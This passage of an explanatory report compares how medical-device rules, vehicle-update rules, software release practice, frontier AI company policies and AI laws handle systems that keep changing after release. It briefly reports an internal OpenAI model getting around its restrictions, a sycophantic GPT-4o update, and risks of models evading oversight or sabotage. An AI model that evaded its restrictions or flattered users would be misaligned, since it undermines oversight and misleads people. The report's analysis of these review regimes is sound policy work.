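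In 2019, the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguished locked algorithms, which give the same result each time they receive the same input and don't change with use, from adaptive algorithms, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. With an adaptive algorithm, the same scan could get a different result a month later. The FDA divided adaptation into learning, which determines how the algorithm should change, and updating, which puts the new version into use. A maker can put a check between the two stages even if the system learns constantly.

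The definition of "locked" fits chatbots awkwardly, because chance and stored memories can change their answers even when the weights are fixed.

To let approved devices improve, the FDA proposed in the same paper that a maker could seek advance approval for a "region of potential changes" around the original device and for the method of making them. The region would have limits, so the maker of a program that used photographs to manage the healing of scars, for example, couldn't use such a plan to turn it into a test for melanoma, where a mistake would be far more dangerous. The FDA thought it might need new legal powers for the scheme, and Congress provided them in December 2022.

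### The three parts of a change control plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and that edition is current. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that this edition has the same three parts and is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". The guidance is advisory, but a maker that departs from its approved plan may be breaking the law.

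The first part of the plan describes the intended changes. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to make them, whether they will be applied manually or automatically, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals. A plan could in principle cover anything from yearly retraining to continuous learning. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that makers set clear limits on how far the device can change.

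The second part is the method for making and testing the changes, including the data, retraining, performance tests and release of the update. Developers must not have access to the test data, and the maker sets the passing marks beforehand. To guard against bio-creep, the maker compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a version fails for reasons connected with the plan, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it. The FDA also asks how the maker will avoid bias if it reuses the same test data, and whether it has criteria for rolling back an update.

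The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes would affect one another, and their combined effect. The assessment can catch harmful combinations that tests of single updates miss. But the maker writes it before making the changes, so it can cover only the interactions the maker foresees.

One of the FDA's examples is a program for intensive care that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly and sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

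The FDA uses letters instead of numbers, but suppose the original version detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is two percentage points. A version that detects 89% and gives far fewer false alarms could go into use without a new application if the test was large enough to rule out a loss of more than two points. A version that detects 85% would need a new application, however few false alarms it gave.

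In a second scenario, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged but unexpectedly enables the program to predict that a patient will become unstable. The maker didn't anticipate this improvement, so the plan contained no method for testing predictions, and the maker would need a new application to market the program for this purpose.

### An update made under a plan

IMVARIA's program Fibresolve reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a change control plan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and runs the original model when this information is missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

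Both versions assessed the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. This means three more patients were correctly diagnosed with the disease and three fewer were wrongly diagnosed with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the high-quality scans for which the program is intended, sensitivity rose from 55.0% to 57.5%.

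The plan required version 2 to meet the original's minimum standards and to show that it was less than ten percentage points worse than the original, but it didn't require an improvement. Version 2 met both requirements. A ten-point margin is generous for a device that already misses many patients, because it would allow about eight more missed diagnoses among the 83.

The original trial used the same 300 patients, so the study isn't an independent test, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. Reusing the patients' data once probably did little harm, since neither version had been trained on it. But if IMVARIA used the same data to choose among ten later versions, it would risk the bias that Feng, Pennello and colleagues found when developers reused test data. The researchers' affiliations also include IMVARIA.

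Under the plan, IMVARIA did not need to submit a new application, and it avoided a new clinical study by comparing the versions on existing cases. The plan did not lead to rapid updating, as the comparison appeared about two years after the original authorisation.

### Few plans, and little sign of learning in use

Most AI medical devices have no predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

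Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans from 2025 alone. Together these already make 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Inconsistent FDA records may be part of the reason. The agency's database did not match its summaries of individual devices for nine of the 34 devices in the radiology study.

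The public summaries also leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge a plan. According to Eglovitch, 72% of them mentioned all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users. None of the radiology summaries described continuous monitoring or how far performance would have to drift before the maker retrained the model. The full plans, which the public can't see, may contain both.

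The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, but there is no well-documented case of an authorised device that changes its own model during use. *AEGIS* describes marketed AI devices as generally locked after authorisation. The FDA lets makers include automatic learning in their plans for updating a device, but makers seem to use these plans for occasional, supervised retraining.

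China doesn't allow medical devices to keep learning while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Its regulator normally reviews every change to the algorithm itself. When a maker only retrains the algorithm on new data, it needs a new review if the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant. This rule could reward weak testing, because a small test is less likely to find a significant difference. The FDA's example creates the opposite incentive, because the maker has to show that any loss in performance is small, which is harder with a small test.

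In 2026, the FDA also denied a request from Harrison.ai to exempt certain radiology software from review before sale. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency cited varying performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA said an earlier clearance may not show that a company is proficient in developing such devices, and suggested change control plans instead. An AI developer whose last five models passed their tests could get the same reply if it asked to release the sixth without testing it.

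### What recalls reveal

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, were involved in 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

The summary doesn't give the number of recalls that followed an update. Since makers rarely change these devices soon after authorisation, many of the early recalls probably involved faults in the version the FDA authorised. If so, they are evidence that a single review before sale misses problems, which matters for fixed releases as much as for continuous updating. The figures can't show whether devices with change control plans are safer, because very few plans existed by November 2024.

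Recalls also miss gradual losses of accuracy. *AEGIS* points out that nobody has to report such a loss to the FDA's database. A locked device can lose accuracy this way if a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients.

### Updates to vehicles

Many cars now receive software over the internet. UN Regulation 156, which came into force in January 2021, requires the maker to have an approved process for managing updates. An approval authority examines the process and certifies it for up to three years. The European Union has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024.

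Before each update, the maker must identify the cars that will receive it and confirm that it is compatible with them. The maker must also assess whether the update affects any system that the authority approved, such as the brakes, or anything else needed for safe driving. If the update would affect a system's approval, the maker must go back to the authority before releasing it. When an update arrives over the internet, the car must have enough power to finish installing it. If installation fails, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

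Under the regulation, the software for approved systems also has an identification number that an inspector can read from the car. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies and found no comparable way to match any of their AI models to its safety evaluations.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts after the cars are sold. When a maker recalls a car, it must report the defect and repair it for free, but the repair can be a software update that the owner receives at home. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on its Autopilot system might not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and sent them an update with more warnings. In April 2024, after crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Part of the update was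 optional, and drivers could reverse that part.

Updates can also cause defects. In October 2021, Tesla sent some owners a test version of its driver-assistance software that caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla quickly withdrew it and sent out a corrected version. It then filed a recall for 11,704 cars, most of which it had already repaired. Because the law required Tesla to report the fault, there is a public record of it even though it lasted only a short time, whereas OpenAI could decide how much to publish about its GPT-4o update.

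### Faster releases of ordinary software

In 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version of its Firefox browser every six weeks. Before that, major versions had often been a year or more apart. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the switch. Users didn't report significantly more bugs after the switch, and developers fixed bugs sooner, but the browser crashed after a shorter time in use.

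Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues analysed 312,502 runs of Firefox tests, most of them manual, in *On rapid releases and software testing* (2015). Before the switch to rapid releases, testers ran the whole set of tests for each release. Afterwards they concentrated on the features and regressions that seemed riskiest, and Mozilla had to hire more contractors because a large community of volunteers was harder to maintain.

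*The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) examined 72,114 bug reports and feature requests. After Mozilla switched to faster releases, resolved issues took a median of 50 days longer to appear in a release. This may be partly because Mozilla used to issue many small updates between its major versions. Under the new system, a change normally spent six weeks in each of two test versions before general release. By the formula for average delay given earlier, a six-week cycle and 12 weeks of testing produce an average wait of 15 weeks.

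The Firefox studies therefore compare two systems that both tested changes before release, so they can't show what would happen without that testing. They are also before-and-after comparisons of one product, and other changes around the same time could have affected the number of crashes. Mozilla changed its test channels and made updates more automatic, and websites became more demanding. Mozilla also soon began offering organisations a slower edition that receives security fixes but few other changes for about a year, so it had reasons to offer both faster and slower releases.

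The surveys by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now run by Google, cover thousands of software teams. They ask how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, how many changes cause failures and how quickly the team recovers. DORA then sorts the teams into groups with similar answers. These are some of the results for 2024:

| Group | Releases | Changes that cause a failure | Time to recover |
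|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Whenever needed, often several a day | 5% | Less than an hour |
| High | Daily to weekly | 20% | Less than a day |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Less than a day |
| Low | Monthly to every six months | 40% | A week to a month |

The teams that released most often had the smallest share of failures, and those that released least often had the largest. But among the groups in between, those that released more often had a larger share of failures, so faster teams weren't always more reliable.

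A low failure rate can still mean many failures. A team that releases once a day with a 5% failure rate has about 18 failures a year, while one that releases every three months with a 40% failure rate has fewer than two. If the first team recovers within an hour each time, its product is faulty for at most 18 hours a year, while the second team's is faulty for at least 11 days. The first team does much better if the harm depends on how long a fault lasts, but the second may do better if every failure can cause irreversible harm.

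The surveys can't establish that frequent releases make software more reliable. Teams with good automatic tests can both release often and break less, and a simple website is easier to update every hour than a bank's software. The survey answers are also the teams' own estimates. DORA forms the groups from the same measures it compares, so large differences between the groups are partly a product of the method.

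In DORA's 2019 survey, teams that needed approval from a senior manager or an outside committee were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval led to fewer failures. Organisations may impose such approval because their systems are already fragile, which would make it look worse than it is. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a meeting between developers and a committee will catch faults that tests have missed.

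### CrowdStrike's fast channel

The security company CrowdStrike used two channels to update Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and looks for attacks. It tested new versions of the program extensively and released them in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small content files describing the suspicious behaviour the program should look for. These went to all customers at once, because attackers' methods change quickly.

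On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a content file that used 21 inputs, but the installed program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the last one, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also set up for 21 inputs. Earlier files of the same type had worked because they accepted any value for the last input, so the program had never had to read it.

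CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Many of the computers crashed again each time they started and could not download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them by hand, and some organisations took days to recover.

A staged rollout would very probably have prevented most of this. The file crashed computers almost immediately, so a trial on a few thousand of them would have revealed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike later introduced staged rollouts for content files and gave customers more control over when they received them. An hour's delay leaves customers exposed to new attacks for an hour longer, but that risk is small compared with the damage from this one file.

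The company had checked what it called software strictly and what it called content less strictly, although either could stop a computer from working. AI developers could make the same mistake if they test new weights for months but change a system prompt or a filter overnight. xAI changed only text when it accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok.

### Which lessons carry over

AI developers could adopt several of these practices with little change. They could set passing marks before training a new version and keep the test data away from the people who train it. They could also give every version an identifier that outsiders can read and release every kind of update in stages.

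The change control plan as a whole is harder to transfer, because it depends on knowing what the product is for. The maker of a patient monitor can define an unstable patient, collect examples and count how many the program misses. A general-purpose model has no single intended use and often no agreed correct answer. New versions also regularly gain abilities that nobody planned. Under the FDA's approach, an unplanned ability that the maker wants to promote needs a new application, so a developer of general models might have to apply for almost every major release. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that even makers of medical AI often can't predict their changes when they apply.

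A plan could still cover particular properties of a general model. For example, a developer might promise that no update will raise the rate of harmful answers to a fixed type of request by more than a stated amount. That would help with dangers the developer has named, but not with one like sycophancy, which OpenAI's release tests didn't measure.

Staged rollouts have a similar limitation. They work best for obvious faults, such as a crashed computer or a car that brakes for no reason, and could easily miss a slight decline in the quality of a chatbot's medical advice.

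## What current company policies and laws review, and when

Most company policies and laws tie review of an AI model to one of four triggers: an increase in training compute, the passage of time, a jump in abilities, or public release. A model that improves slightly every day may never meet any of these except the passage of time. Whether anyone reviews it therefore depends on which trigger the policy or law uses and who decides that it has been met.

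### From compute to the calendar

The first company policies used effective compute to decide when to test models. Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous abilities whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to account for fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 required tests at every doubling. In its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

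In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests in the first year finished three days late. The company then extended the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The tests were also supposed to leave a margin of safety for a further sixfold increase, but Anthropic found that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence.

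Compute multiples also became a poorer guide to ability. OpenAI dropped the doubling rule when it rewrote its framework in April 2025. It said it could increasingly improve models without a major training run and was building automatic tests to keep up.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a new model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy so that the main review followed a regular schedule instead of the release of each new model.

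### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. Each report covers every public model in use on a stated date no more than 30 days before publication. It describes the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted report from August 2026.

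Anthropic must produce an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. In the second case, it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

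Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to represent the public interest. The board and the trust need to approve the report only when the decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already creating similar risks.

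Outside review is compulsory only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their opinion can arrive after the decision.

A company can meet the threshold by observing or expecting AI progress at twice the normal rate, if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had published a report concluding, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met it. Both statements can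 be true, since the second covers only one model. But Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if the trust asks for one or a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, so a finding about the company's future may not be enough to require one.

Anthropic has also accepted outside reviews that aren't tied to a release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company now also works with evaluators embedded among its staff.

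On November 30, Anthropic added a 14-day delay between finishing a new frontier model and using it to make future models more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and that Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The objection is reasonable, since a researcher could describe much of the same work as either safety or capability research. The rule applies to models that advance the frontier, so a small update to an existing model would probably not start a new wait.

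### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two companies still review by model. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that an existing safeguards report doesn't cover. Its examples include important agents that only OpenAI's staff use, major changes in how people can use an existing model, and small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A board committee can overrule the leadership.

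The framework covers severe harms involving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It therefore would not have required a review of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, leaving OpenAI's ordinary release process to catch the problem.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company sets the alert thresholds in its early-warning tests below these levels to leave time to respond before a model reaches one. It assesses a frontier model before its first public release and again if a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. If a model reaches a critical level, an internal governance body must accept a written safety case before general release. For some levels related to AI research, the same requirement applies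 before large-scale internal use.

At all three companies, employees run the main tests and decide what the results mean. Outside evaluators advise the companies, but none of the policies gives outsiders a general power to stop an update.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models.

Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. For most uses, including hiring, the maker does this itself. Under Article 43(4), the maker must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended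 purpose.

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning in use, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the maker determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The exception does not cover changes in performance beyond what the maker documented. The arrangement resembles a predetermined change control plan for a medical device, although for most high-risk systems no regulator approves the plan first.

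EU legislators agreed to postpone the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

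The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover when a modified model counts as new. If the original developer keeps training it, every later version belongs to the same model, and the developer's duties continue. If another company modifies the model, that company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to the guidelines, few modifications met that threshold at the time.

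The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, also from July 2025, sets out more detailed duties. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. Before release, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, for example if further training or new tools make the model materially more capable. When the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a full risk assessment before offering the changed version to customers.

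The Code also requires each signatory to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. The signatory can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment.

### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report, which no official has to approve, before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must also summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk and any part outsiders played in them.

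The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to require a report. Two companies could therefore make the same update and lawfully reach different conclusions about whether to report it. Large developers must also review their frameworks every year and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

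New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A 2026 amendment removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It now uses the same compute threshold and requires similar reports on new and substantially modified models. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

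No US federal law requires a developer to have a model tested before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models under voluntary agreements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes another voluntary arrangement, which the White House announced in September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies will monitor models during training and deployment, but the accord does not specify a government-appointed auditor or a single test method.

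The table compares the main texts.

| Text | What triggers a review | Evidence | Who decides | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Three to six months since the last report, a significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | Tests of ability and behaviour, safeguards, and risks weighed against benefits | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and trust | Covered in the next report, or sooner if the increase is significant |
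| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A new or updated deployment that could reach an uncovered danger threshold | Automatic tests, deeper expert tests and a safeguards report | Company leadership, on internal advice | Reviewed after an unexpectedly large gain or a major change in use |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | First public release, or an early-warning alarm | Early-warning tests, and a safety case at critical levels | Internal governance bodies | Reviewed after meaningful new abilities or a material improvement |
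| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | First sale or a substantial modification | Conformity assessment and technical documentation | Usually the maker, and an outside body for some uses | Exempt if the maker planned and documented them |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, with the Code | Release, a material change in the case for safety, or six months for the most capable models | Model Report and full risk assessment | The developer, with the AI Office able to intervene | Full assessment before a deliberate material change reaches customers |
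| California's SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Published report, with a summary of risk assessments | The developer | Reported if they meet the developer's own definition |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | The developer | Much the same as in California |

### A model that changes every day

Suppose a large company trains a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations, reviews it thoroughly and releases it. Every night after that, the company trains the public version further with 10^22 operations, one twenty-thousandth of the original amount. Each update passes automated tests, but it also raises the model's score on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons by a tenth of a point. That change is too small to notice in one day, but after a year the score has risen by 36.5 points.

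The calendar clause in Anthropic's 2023 rules would have triggered a review of this after about three months and nine points of change. The compute clause would not have helped, because at this rate the model's training compute would take 164 years to grow fourfold.

Anthropic's current policy would also catch the rise through its scheduled reports, but more slowly. A change made just after one report's coverage date could wait 30 days for that report to appear and another six months for the next. By then the company would have made about 210 updates, and the score would be 21 points higher. The rule on significantly more capable models could catch the rise sooner, because it compares a model with those Anthropic has already analysed, not with yesterday's version. But it is unclear whether a nightly update counts as publicly deploying "a model", and someone would have to rerun the test to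 know that the score had risen.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both use fixed danger levels, which helps when a model changes in small steps. The steps add up, so a test that the company repeated every month would eventually show that the model had reached a danger level. The frameworks' rules on updates are weaker, because they call for deeper tests when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain or a material improvement. No single small update would do either, so a company that assessed only the latest change would never find a reason to run those tests.

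In the EU, the nightly updates would never count as a new general-purpose model, because the same developer makes them all. If another company made them, it would take 18 years to reach the threshold of a third of the original compute. The Code would instead require the developer to give the AI Office a new Model Report after six months, when the score had risen by about 18 points. If the developer noticed earlier that the changes had materially undermined its case for safety, it would have to complete a full assessment before offering the next such update to customers. Of all these texts, the Code comes closest to combining a regular deadline with a required assessment before release.

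The high-risk rules would give a different result. Suppose an employer's software uses the model to rank applicants, and the same updates gradually make its rankings less accurate. If the maker had documented nightly updates and a minimum accuracy in advance, the updates would need no new assessment until accuracy fell below that minimum. If it had documented nothing, it would have to judge whether each update affected compliance, and it could truthfully conclude every night that the update did not. The definition refers to "a change" and doesn't say whether many small changes should be counted together. A regulator might well decide to do so, and the Act's requirement to monitor systems after sale would provide some of the data needed.

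California's law would be the easiest to satisfy. The developer could define a substantial modification as one that clearly increases a dangerous capability, compare each version only with the one before, and publish nothing all year. This would be legal unless the developer had promised in its own framework to compare new versions with the original. New York's law would probably work the same way.

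Policies and laws that compare a model with a fixed level or an earlier assessment can catch gradual change, while those that look at one modification at a time can miss it, as in the simulations of diagnostic software. A review on a fixed date takes place even if nobody has noticed a change, but it allows months of unreviewed change. Most of these reviews happen while the model is already in use.

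The hypothetical company has one public version to examine, but *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers models that learn separately for each user. A developer might remove racial bias from a model, another firm might adapt the model for insurance, and an insurance agent might then unintentionally teach it to discriminate. The developer no longer controls the model, and the agent who does lacks the developer's expertise to find the problem. For high-risk uses, the AI Act can transfer the maker's duties to a customer who substantially modifies a system. That seems fair when a company deliberately retrains a system, but the agent might acquire those duties without knowing it.

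Wilf-Townsend adds that rules for whole companies, which some experts prefer to rules for individual models, would have a similar weakness if the important changes happened after the model left the developer. For example, Anthropic's Risk Reports can cover a nightly update to one shared model, but a report on a million separate copies would have to describe how far the copies could drift.

### Months of use before release

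Rules triggered by release also miss earlier use of a model. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos internally in February 2026. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to find flaws in their software. General users got a model of this class only in June. Tech Trenches quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

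According to the model's system card, Anthropic held an alignment review before allowing its staff to use the model widely, which it had never done for an earlier model. The review lasted only 24 hours, the company designed it itself, and the public learned of it only in April.

The delay protected the public from a model with unusual hacking abilities, but it also extended the time in which only internal rules and a few legal duties applied. A more cautious release policy can therefore prolong this period. A model in internal use can still do harm, because it may have access to the company's code, its security systems and the training of its successor. OpenAI's long-task model got around its restrictions while only staff were using it.

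SB 53 partly addresses the problem by requiring large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A model that staff started using in February might first appear in a summary in May. The public can't see these summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests.

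Anthropic's own rule is stricter in one way, because the analysis must be public. But the 30 days start when the company determines that an internal model is significantly riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. For models that fall between two Risk Reports, the next report must explain how Anthropic decided to use them internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

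EU law is less clear about internal use. The Act's duties mostly apply to models that a developer places on the market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. That exclusion may not cover a company that uses an unreleased model to write the software for its public chatbot. Signatories of the Code must also run lighter tests during development at points they choose, such as on a set date, after a set amount of computing, or when they widen access to the model.

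The gap between Anthropic's internal and released models remained after Mythos. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that charts Anthropic published on December 4 include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

Leaving such models out can distort the public's view of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. With recent internal models included, the estimated rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one.

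### Strong models below the compute threshold

The charts appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them with considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a follow-up clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training.

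SB 53 therefore doesn't treat most of these models as frontier models, and neither will the RAISE Act. Anthropic may publish safety reports on them anyway, and its policy covers public models of any size. But under the two state laws, the company could substantially modify such a model without having to report on it to anyone. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover those trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

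A comment on backslashN's post points out that the disclosure doesn't rule out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more than the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's models may also be unusually efficient, in which case the threshold would work better for other companies.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, nevertheless thinks a threshold of 10^26 can miss strong models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports his view that the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point in California but has favoured 10^25 since June.

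A fixed compute threshold misses more models as algorithms improve. Anthropic's policy gives a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations this year would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Within three years, a model of the same ability would fall below the EU's threshold too.

Continuous updating makes the problem worse, because a small amount of later training can add a lot of ability. Jared Kaplan's essay gives evidence of this for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reproduces some of the figures, with scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability:

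| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were almost identical after pretraining, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher, largely because of later reinforcement learning. A rule based on pretraining loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. If a company improved its model every night by reinforcement learning, this measure might hardly change.

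SB 53 counts the computing used for later training, but this brings a smaller model over California's threshold only if there is a lot of it. If the daily model had started at 6 × 10^25 operations instead of 2 × 10^26 and added 10^22 every night, it would take about 11 years to reach the threshold, however capable it became in the meantime.

An AI system can become more capable without additional training compute. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that lets a model with 4 billion weights match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini by using more computing on each answer. A developer could introduce that method overnight. The Code of Practice lists an increase in the computing used for answers among the reasons to update a Model Report, but the compute thresholds in EU, California and New York law count only training compute.

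## Proposals for reviewing systems that keep changing

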